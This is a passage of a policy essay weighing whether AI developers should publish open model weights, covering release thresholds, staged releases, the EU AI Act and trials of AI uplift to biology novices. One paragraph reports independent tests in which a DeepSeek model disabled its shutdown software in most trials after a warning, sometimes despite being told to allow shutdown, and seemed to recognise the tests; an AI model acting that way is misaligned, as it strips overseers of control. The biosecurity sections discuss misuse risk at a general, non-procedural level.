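With the same $b$ and $q$, a 50% chance that a rival will cause the harm anyway raises the threshold from 21 to 42. A 90% chance raises it to 210, and a developer certain that a rival will cause the harm has no reason to wait. If the rival's release also supplied the benefits, the public would lose less from waiting, and the threshold would be lower. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how quickly rivals catch up.

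Suppose two developers have equally good models, $H$ is 30, and each is sure the other will publish. Each can truthfully claim that its own release adds no harm, so both publish. If they had agreed to wait, $r$ would have been zero and waiting would have been better. The argument therefore supports a rule that binds everyone much more strongly than it supports restraint by one company. Amodei accepts this, since he wrote that testing would have to be global to work and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. India's chief economic adviser wanted an international agreement on what developers may not release, comparable to the treaty against biological weapons. No such agreement exists, so a developer deciding today has to use the actual value of $r$.

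### Small chances and many users

A difficulty claim is usually about one attacker, but a release reaches everyone. If $n$ people each independently have a probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Suppose that ten million people download a model and one in 10,000 of them tries to cause a catastrophe. If each of those 1,000 attempts has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%. All 1,000 people would find misuse extremely hard, and a developer who tested the model with a few dozen volunteers would almost certainly see nobody succeed. One successful fraud among millions of users would be trivial, but one success could be enough to cause a pandemic.

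This argument is easy to overstate. The risk depends on how many people would seriously attempt misuse, and they are a tiny and unknown fraction of those who download the weights. Only successes that would not have happened without the release count against it.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that a shared obstacle, such as a material nobody can obtain, has a 90% chance of stopping everyone, and that if it doesn't, each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still one in 10,000, but the chance of at least one success falls to 6.3%. If the obstacle were certain to hold, the chance would be zero however many people tried. A large number of users therefore makes success more likely when the difficulty varies from person to person, but not when the same bottleneck stops all of them.

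The historical record suggests that $p$ has been small. Astral Codex Ten points out that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents is zero. A median is a poor guide to the rare worst case, which is what the argument concerns, but the record is still reasonable evidence that would-be attackers have been few and mostly incompetent. It is weaker evidence about what they could do with a much better adviser.

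### Whether the argument forbids everything

All publication is irreversible. Nobody can take back a microbiology textbook or a free tool for finding security flaws once it is published, and someone can imagine either leading to disaster. If irreversibility and an imaginable disaster were enough to justify withholding, very little would be published.

Arrow and Fisher did not think irreversibility was enough to rule out an action. In a passage quoted in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), they wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". The waiting condition treats irreversibility in the same way. It easily allows the publication of a textbook, because $q$ is very small and other textbooks would supply the same information.

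The charge has more force when the possible harm is enormous. For a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, $H$ is between $30 trillion and $300 trillion, using Greenblatt's figures for deaths and the value of a life. If open weights are worth $10 billion in each period, waiting is better when the chance that the release leads to such a pandemic is above one in 3,000 on the lower figure, or one in 30,000 on the higher. No existing test could make anyone 99.97% confident that misuse will stay hard. At these stakes, the rule would block any model with the slightest connection to biology, and many research papers too.

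Tiny probabilities can also favour release, as they did in Greenblatt's estimate. A developer has decided against release in advance if they count a one in 3,000 chance of causing a pandemic but ignore an equal chance that outside researchers with the weights would prevent a comparable disaster.

The charge succeeds against anyone who would withhold weights merely because a catastrophe is conceivable, but it largely fails against someone who can credibly explain how the particular model could lead to that harm and name a test result that would permit release. Unlike a ban on every capable open model, Amodei's July position comes close to meeting both conditions, although he left the thresholds open.

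Some fields give more reason for caution than others. India's chief economic adviser opposed a general ban but made an exception for biology, arguing that people can block and patch a computer virus but not a biological one that is already spreading. Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral on open weights, uses a related test of whether waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. Hacking doesn't justify pre-emptive restriction under that test, since governments would respond to billions of dollars in damage long before society collapsed.

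### Whether waiting teaches anything

Waiting has option value only if the developer learns something, as Fisher points out. In the example, a developer who waits and learns nothing loses the first period's benefit. The choice is then between releasing now and never releasing, and never releasing is justified only if the harm is above 40. A developer who keeps asking for one more period without saying what it expects to learn therefore has to show a harm above 40.

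A test that catches only some failures may not justify waiting either. Suppose the test catches half of them, and the developer publishes whenever it finds nothing. On the same figures, waiting is then never the best choice. The developer does better to publish at once if the harm is below 40, and never to publish if it is above 40. The test has to catch slightly more than half of the failures before waiting is best for any level of harm. If it catches 80%, waiting is best for harms between 26 and 96. The case for withholding therefore depends on the quality of testing almost as much as the case for release does.

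It may also be that only a release can provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. They contrast it with research into the medicinal properties of wild plants, which scientists can do without clearing the land. They accept that the case for some development becomes stronger if only development can provide the information.

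Model weights fall in between. A developer can fine-tune its own model to see how dangerous it becomes, run experiments with volunteers and watch how customers misuse hosted access. But it can't reproduce what thousands of strangers would try over several years. Astral Codex Ten in effect relies on dependent learning when it recommends letting open releases continue until something goes wrong. It expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, so it predicts the first AI-assisted attack would kill few people and frighten governments into acting.

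The post concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attack in between. To illustrate with invented numbers, if serious attempts come once every five years on average and the dangerous interval lasts one year, the chance of any attempt in that interval is only about 18%. The post answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent too, and that hacking alone will alarm governments. Both are plausible, but a ban that followed the first attack would stop only later releases. Fisher and Hanemann's reasoning supports *some* development, such as an exploratory well, which is much smaller than an oil field. The nearest equivalent for weights is to publish a weaker model first.

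### Who pays for the wait

In the example, the difficulty claim is true 95% of the time, and waiting then loses a period's benefit without preventing any harm. The people who lose that benefit are easy to overlook because nothing visible happens to them. Hugging Face's staff were an exception because they could report that hosted models had refused to help them during an attack. Mishcon de Reya describes others who lose out, namely some clients whose classified or legally privileged material can't leave their own systems, and security testers whom commercial providers regularly refuse to help even though they have written permission to attack a system. The firm considers running open weights locally the only reliable way to do that testing at present.

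Withholding can favour sophisticated attackers over defenders. Commey shows that this happens whenever those attackers find substitutes for the model faster than defenders do. In the illustrative case, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. If the model is equally useful to both, a release raises the attackers' expected capability one year later by 39% of the model's full value and the defenders' by 50%. This narrows the gap between them, but the release also raises the capability of many less capable opportunists by nearly 100% of that value.

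Which effect matters more depends on the field. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a model directly to find and repair flaws, so withholding it does them real harm. In biology, a hospital gains little protection from downloading the same weights as a terrorist, because it still needs vaccines, tests and ventilation. Harm to defenders is therefore a much stronger reason to release a model that is good at hacking than one that is good at virology.

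Developers are poor judges of this trade-off. Commey notes that a company selling hosted access keeps its subscription revenue whether or not withholding makes anyone safer, and doesn't bear the losses of the defenders it shuts out. It may therefore withhold more than is good for society. A company that publishes weights to undercut a competitor may release too much, because other people bear the harm from misuse.

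### Closed weights can leak

Withholding weights also protects nobody if they are stolen or leaked. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned in the filing that hackers could gain access to information about its models, and named states and its own staff as possible sources of the threat. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, partly to set up computing systems that better protect weights from theft.

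In the waiting calculation, theft raises $r$, just as a rival's release does. How much it raises $r$ depends on what the thief does with the weights. A state that steals them has strong reasons to keep them to itself, which adds one capable holder and leaves millions of others without the model. The argument from many users still holds in that case, though withholding has not stopped that state. If the thief instead posts the weights online, the developer has given up the benefits of release for nothing.

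Mishcon de Reya concludes that closed weights may gain time but won't materially change the long-term outcome. Supporters of withholding can agree that closed weights may gain time, since that is their only aim in waiting. But they have to show that the weights will stay secure throughout the wait, and that someone will use the time to test the model or strengthen defences.

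## The case for releasing by thresholds and stages

A developer who withholds weights to gain time will eventually have to decide whether to publish them. Some people want developers to state in advance what evidence would justify publication, and to widen access in steps as that evidence comes in. The claim that misuse would be hard would then have to meet a stated standard. Until it does, the developer can still offer access that it can revoke, such as hosted access or a trial with selected partners.

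In July 2025, releasing model weights by thresholds and stages was mostly a proposal. *Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found that the industry had no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. In the second half of 2026, three developers of open-weight models (DeepSeek, Thinking Machines Lab and Z.ai) each explained publicly how they were making that decision.

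### DeepSeek's three levels

Until December 2026, DeepSeek published the weights of nearly all its large models, according to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*. On 3 December it released a summary of a policy under which it may withhold its strongest models. The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI.

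DeepSeek compares each new model with its rivals separately in each area. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains why: a model can trail in general rankings and still be worryingly good at one specific task. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out the three levels and their rules:

- **Level 1.** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer hosted access and publish the weights.
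- **Level 2.** The model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier, meaning the best models anywhere. Before any release, DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, apply strict safeguards and obtain explicit approval. Before publishing the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider releasing it in stages.
- **Level 3.** The model equals or beats the global frontier. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, and may not publish the weights unless it can show, and record internally, a sufficient margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red lines.

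A red line is a limit beyond which DeepSeek considers the risk unacceptable. Reports differ on how strictly the Level 3 rule binds the company. IT之家 describes a prohibition, but the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes a sentence saying the company "may" stop the release.

Inc. Russia reports that an internal ethics committee at DeepSeek approves Level 2 models. If DeepSeek cannot show the margin at Level 3, it can postpone the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. It can also sell hosted access, which it assesses separately. Exame quotes the company as writing that the question is usually through which channel and under what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to release it. Tse and colleagues had written much the same in their framework for open-weight developers.

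Filters on DeepSeek's online service do not come with a downloaded copy of the model, so the company tests the model without them before deciding whether to release the weights. But this test does not show what someone could make the model do by fine-tuning it.

Unlike Kapoor and colleagues' method, DeepSeek's policy specifies who bears the burden of proof when a risk is unknown, and this varies by level. At Level 3 the company has to demonstrate a margin, so an unknown risk counts against publication. At Level 1 an unknown risk counts in favour of publication, because the company only has to show that someone else has already published a stronger model.

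### When a rival publishes first

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that difference. Suppose tests score a new model from 0 to 100 in each of the four areas, and a rival then publishes an open-weight model that outperforms it in all four.

| Risk area | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | Level | Rival's open model | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 50 | 80 | 2 | 65 | 1 |
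| Chemical and biological | 35 | 40 | 70 | 1 | 45 | 1 |
| Manipulation | 72 | 60 | 70 | 3 | 75 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 60 | 1 | 50 | 1 |

Before the rival's release, the score for manipulation puts the whole model at Level 3, because a developer cannot publish weights for some purposes and withhold them for others. DeepSeek would have to show a margin of safety for manipulation and complete the Level 2 checks for cyberattacks. If it failed, it might train and publish a less persuasive version.

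After the rival's release, the new model is at Level 1 in every area. DeepSeek may now publish it even though the model hasn't changed, and IT之家 doesn't list a red-line analysis among the conditions at that level. If the rival had scored only 68 for manipulation, the new model would have stayed at Level 3.

The lower level is partly justified, because someone planning a disinformation campaign can already download the rival's model. But the second model might be cheaper to run or easier to adapt, and it gives people another source if hosting sites take the first one down. More seriously, if the red line for manipulation were at 70, both models would be over it, and DeepSeek could publish the second without ever checking it against that line.

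This would matter less if every developer followed DeepSeek's rules. The first company to overtake the best open model would then be at Level 2 or 3 and would have to do the analysis. The rules fail when one developer skips the analysis, because that developer's model becomes the standard for everyone else. This seems likely to happen, because *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. The standard can also move fast. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard within a day of being announced. If DeepSeek's rules had been in force when Moonshot published the weights, K3 would have raised the limit for Level 1 in any risk area where it beat earlier open models, regardless of what Moonshot had tested.

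The boundary of Level 3 moves too, and with less justification. A model at Level 3 drops to Level 2 as soon as OpenAI or Anthropic releases something better, even if their safeguards keep the new model's abilities from most attackers. DeepSeek could then publish weights it had been withholding, and it would not have to show a margin of safety, although neither the model nor society's defences had changed. Comparison with the closed frontier is a reasonable way to identify models that can do things nobody has studied yet, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the downloaded weights could cause.

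A developer could fix most of this by doing the red-line analysis at every level and using the comparison with rivals only to decide how much further testing a model needs. Tse and colleagues come close to this. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and they would suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, whatever rivals have published. Models beyond the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, and models well below it would get a simpler evaluation. But the simpler evaluation might not detect that a model had crossed a red line.

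### How wide a margin

DeepSeek acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is only beginning. According to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, the company described the rules as precautions for a period without settled regulation and promised to revise them as expert opinion and international agreements develop. Tse and colleagues found that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, so few could have done better. But since the red lines depend on judgement, any estimate of how far a model is from crossing them does too.

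Engineers can state a safety margin for a bridge because they know roughly what load will break it. For an AI model, the uncertainty may be larger than the margin. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that a release leads to some disaster, and estimates the chance at 0.4%. The limit is 2.5 times the estimate. But if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.08% to 2%, so the risk may exceed the company's limit.

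Tse and colleagues argue that risk estimates are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the remaining risk depends on whether safety training survives further training by outsiders. They want developers to report that uncertainty, and to treat a model as dangerous at a lower capability level if they plan to publish its weights. Both recommendations make sense, but neither defines a "sufficient" margin. A developer could make "sufficient" testable by naming, before the evaluation, the results that would prevent publication. Otherwise two honest experts could disagree about whether the same results were a pass, and the developer could choose which expert to believe.

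### Whether the world is ready

The American developer Thinking Machines Lab set out its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026, shortly after it released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The paper poses two questions about any release. The first is whether the model is safe, which the company investigates by testing what harmful tasks the model can do, how accessible it is and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. The second is whether the world is ready for it, which depends on defences such as organisations' ability to repair their systems early or catch an attack in progress.

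At each step the company aims to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Options short of publishing the weights include a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. Hosted fine-tuning is particularly useful because customers modify the model in ways the developer would not have thought of, while the developer can still watch and stop them. Ordinary hosted access provides much less evidence about such modifications.

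A rival's release can lower a model's level at DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that defences are ready. A hospital with unrepaired computers is no safer because another company has published a dangerous model. Improved readiness also gives a developer a reason to reconsider withholding a model. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, expects some models it holds back to become less risky as defences improve.

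Readiness is harder to measure than a test score, however, and it varies from place to place. Tse and colleagues include it in their thresholds as "societal resilience", and accept that the same model may be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. But people everywhere can download published weights. A developer judging readiness therefore has to consider the countries and institutions with the weakest defences, and if it waits for all of them, it may never publish anything.

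Thinking Machines Lab has not yet had to face that problem in public. Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether its weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It called a negative answer "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its accessibility or its capacity for customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. This is more careful than DeepSeek's Level 1, which requires only a comparison of capabilities, but it still rests largely on marginal risk. A model well ahead of every other open one would be a real test of the question about readiness.

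### Two weeks

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, present this as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai broadened access through the API, and it published the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations.

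*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of security exploits. Z.ai also published the model's scores on two cybersecurity tests, so outsiders had some evidence of its capabilities in advance.

Z.ai made this delay less useful by announcing its length at launch. It wrote that the weights would be public "soon in two weeks", in a statement quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Evidence can change the outcome of such a stage only if the company is willing to break its promise. Z.ai may have been willing, but customers and competitors had good reason to expect the weights on time. A more convincing announcement would have named the findings that would extend the delay.

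Two weeks is enough to run automated tests and let experts try known methods, but it is a short time for discovering how people misuse a model. If a certain kind of misuse appears on average once every 13 weeks of hosted access, the chance of seeing it is about 14% within two weeks and 86% within six months. A stage this short is therefore worthwhile mainly for what the partners find or for the repairs that defenders make in the meantime.

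Thinking Machines Lab points out that AI improves so fast that long stages would leave defenders learning about an outdated model. How long a stage should last therefore depends on what the developer needs to learn from it. A developer can find out in days whether a model writes working exploits, but may need months to find out whether customers use it against real targets.

Once the weights are public, a licence can set conditions on their use, but it can't replace the controls of the earlier stages. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash, a version with 320 billion weights, under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification and doesn't prohibit any particular use. A stricter licence might not have achieved much. Licence terms can influence companies that have lawyers and reputations, but someone planning a crime will ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people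 used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

### Who checks

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers build the models, while AI safety institutes, specialists and international bodies assess them and define the thresholds. Governments would enforce safeguards and prepare society for misuse. The paper proposes this division because one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous, and nobody could verify whether a company followed its own safety framework. Meta, for example, had published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its framework.

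The European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to an outside rule. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models that pose such risk. Their developers must evaluate them, test them against simulated attackers, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. It requires a safety margin that allows for testing errors and for people getting around safeguards, but it lets the developer choose the size of that margin, so the EU has not solved DeepSeek's problem either.

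The code does provide for outside checks. METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework in the code's terms that includes independent assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents, a review at least once a year and public summaries where necessary. But the code waives the outside evaluation for "similarly safe or safer models", a category that has its own section in a later version by METR (2025). One security duty also depends on rivals, much as DeepSeek's levels do. Developers no longer have to protect a model's unreleased weights with measures such as encryption once a more capable open-weight model is on the market.

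| Approach | Who decides | On what evidence | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The company, through an ethics committee at Level 2 | Comparison with rivals, red-line analysis, tests without online filters | Nobody has to see the Level 3 record, which is internal |
| Thinking Machines Lab | The company | Tests of the model and the state of defences | Four organisations tested Inkling at the company's invitation |
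| Z.ai, for GLM-5.3 | The company | Two weeks of safety evaluation | Security partners that the company vetted |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Developers, within thresholds that outside evaluators define | Risk assessment and demonstrated safety | Safety institutes and other specialists |
| EU Act and code | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | Evaluations, simulated attacks, incident reports | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |

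Developers have reasons to judge their own models leniently. Inc. Russia lists the availability of DeepSeek's models among the company's main advantages over OpenAI and Anthropic, so an ethics committee that blocks a release harms the business. The committee could also be too strict for commercial reasons, because companies that can't download a model may depend more on DeepSeek's hosted service. An outsider who sees neither the tests nor the reasoning can't tell whether the committee weighed the risks carefully or chose what suited the business.

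Outsiders have usually had little safety evidence to examine. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an October 2026 SemiAnalysis study, which found that safety test results had been published for only 3.6%, or about 31, of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for the gravest risks by September 2025, but Chinese companies did not announce the details of such work.

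Independent testers can do some safety testing without a developer's help. In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API, with no funding or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The results are evidence about loss of control, one of DeepSeek's four risk areas. But Fangcun warned that the model often appeared to recognise the tests. Customers were also already using the model by the time the tests ended.

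An outside check on open weights can prevent harm only if it comes before publication. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a company that has published the weights can take down only its own copy.

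## Testing whether a model makes misuse easier for people

Testing a model on its own shows what it can do, but to find out whether it makes misuse easier, researchers have to give it to some people, keep it from others and compare how the two groups perform. Many of these experiments concern biology, the field where people most often claim that misuse is hard. They usually argue that biological work depends on tacit knowledge.

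### Skill that is hard to write down

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak describe several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some of it is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Some is physical skill, such as handling delicate samples. Some is spread across a team, with each member knowing only part of the job.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) make the best-known case that this protects the public. Both scholars studied how scientists in weapons programmes and ordinary laboratories worked, and concluded that instructions and materials were not enough. People learned the necessary skills by working beside others who had them, so the skills spread slowly, and a team that broke up could lose them. Secrecy made learning harder, because a covert group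 can't freely ask outsiders why an experiment failed. If they are right, the text a model supplies is what attackers need least help with.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey replied in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that people can put much of this knowledge into words, so a model can pass it on. If they are right, a model could coach a covert group and help it troubleshoot, much as India's chief economic adviser argued. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a demonstration that leading models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus, though such guidance is useful only to someone who can follow it.

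Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, think people in this debate lump together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that learning to carry out a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the easier skills. To show that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an annual bioengineering competition. However, most of those students had teachers and no need to hide what they were doing, so the figures are weak evidence of what someone could learn alone.

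### How the steps multiply

A model's help matters more if it reaches many steps of a plan. Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmful plan has five steps, and that an attacker has a 0.3 chance of completing each one, whatever happened at the others. The chance of completing all five is

$$0.3^5 = 0.00243,$$

or about 0.24%.

| What the model does | Chance of completing the plan | Multiple of the original chance |
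|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24% | 1 |
| Doubles the chance at one step | 0.49% | 2 |
| Doubles the chance at all five steps | 7.8% | 32 |

If four of the five steps require tacit knowledge that the model can't supply, even perfect help with the fifth would raise the overall chance of success only to 0.81%. A model that coaches people through every step could raise it far more, even if an experiment on any single step found only a moderate benefit. A good trial therefore has to follow people through the whole sequence.

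The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which ignores differences between people. Suppose a quarter of would-be attackers are competent and have a 0.9 chance at every step, while the rest have a 0.1 chance. The average at each step is still 0.3, but 14.8% of the whole group would complete the plan, almost all of them from the competent quarter. That is about 60 times as many as multiplying the averages would give. Researchers who measured each step separately and multiplied the averages would badly underestimate the danger.

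Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that people who want to carry out biological attacks rarely have the expertise and resources to do so, and warns that widespread access to AI could narrow this gap. In its example, a model that made one motivated but incompetent person competent would raise that person's chance of success from one in 100,000 to 59%.

Multiplying the chances of success at each step also ignores repeated attempts. If each try at a step has a 30% chance of success and the tries are independent, five tries at each step raise the chance of getting past any one step to 83%, and of getting past all five to 40%. Attackers have limited materials and money, and repeating a mistake they don't understand won't help them. But a model that can explain why an attempt failed makes each new attempt more useful, so help with troubleshooting may matter more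 than help with the original plan.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use both AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

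Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

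The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The developers' safety classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, were off, as they would be for someone running downloaded weights.

The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

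Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. On the core task that novices found easiest, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis, they pooled data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true figure with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI moderately reducing the chance of success, more than doubling it, or having an effect anywhere in between.

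Hong and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between participants and between tasks, estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the estimate of 1.4 for each task would give too high a figure, nearly a tripling, because it assumes the tasks are independent. One likely reason the model's estimate is lower is that the people who finish several tasks are the most able and have the least room to improve.

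### What the trial could not exclude

Only nine people completed the core tasks, which is too few to distinguish a useless model from a fairly useful one. Since five people in the internet group finished, the trial's statistical test would have shown a significant benefit at the usual 5% level only if at least 13 of the 77 people in the AI group, or 17%, had finished. The confidence interval extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, which is also about 17%. So the trial could not rule out that AI made novices two and a half times as likely to complete the sequence, though a fourfold increase is hard to reconcile with the results.

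Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. They calculated that, at the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing.

These differences matter when many people try. Among 1,000 people working under the same conditions, a completion rate of 6.6% means 66 completions, and 17% means about 170. Completing these tasks in a well-stocked laboratory is very different from carrying out an attack, but a developer can't cite the trial as proof that AI gives novices no uplift.

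The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines predictions about the trial by specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of forecasting). On average, they expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. One of the researchers who ran the trial wrote for METR (2026) that the result surprised most of these forecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

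The forecasters were also too optimistic about the internet group, so the trial supports the claim that the whole sequence is hard for a novice working alone. It gives less support to the claim that every part of laboratory work takes years to learn. Hong and colleagues expected the easiest core task to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn its techniques from a mentor, yet more than half the internet group mastered it without one. Jia and colleagues seem to be right about some individual skills, but Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel's argument better describes what happened when novices had to combine those skills.

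### Where the novices went wrong

One of the core tasks began with choosing which materials to request, which participants could do entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 people in the AI group got far enough to request materials for this task and that 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. On those figures, nearly four in five of the people who had planned correctly failed at the laboratory work, which looks like strong evidence that tacit knowledge is important.

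In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report a different explanation. Their team from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 requested several alternatives, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did.

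So hands-on skill was probably a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, and bad advice from the models was a larger one. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices would have struggled to notice the errors. But 41% may be too high for the whole group, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the practical work even with good advice.

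The distinction matters for open weights because bad advice is a much less lasting obstacle than lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and answered badly written questions much better. A novice repeating the trial today would probably get a better plan, but only another laboratory trial could show whether that novice would complete more of the work.

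The participants' opinions suggest that better advice would not remove every difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

### Novices at a computer

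Experiments without laboratory work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the American company Scale AI, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Some participants used only the internet, while others could also consult several leading models of mid-2025. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

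The AI users' accuracy rate was about 3.4 times the other group's, which is a large improvement. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, and other publications have repeated that figure, but it is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

Some of the problems came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark about solving practical problems in virology experiments. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for measuring and comparing performance. In the form that Zhang and colleagues describe, each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model has to identify all the true ones. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed one time in 32, or about 3%. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, not much better than guessing. Novices with AI scored 27.7%, above the 22.2%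 average of expert virologists who had answered the questions without AI.

This finding weakens the argument that a model adds little because its information is already online. Both groups had internet access, but the people without AI could rarely turn what they found into a correct answer. The virology result depends on few people, though, because only ten participants, none with a scientific background, did the written and multiple-choice tests. Each answered many questions. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, did the longer computing tasks.

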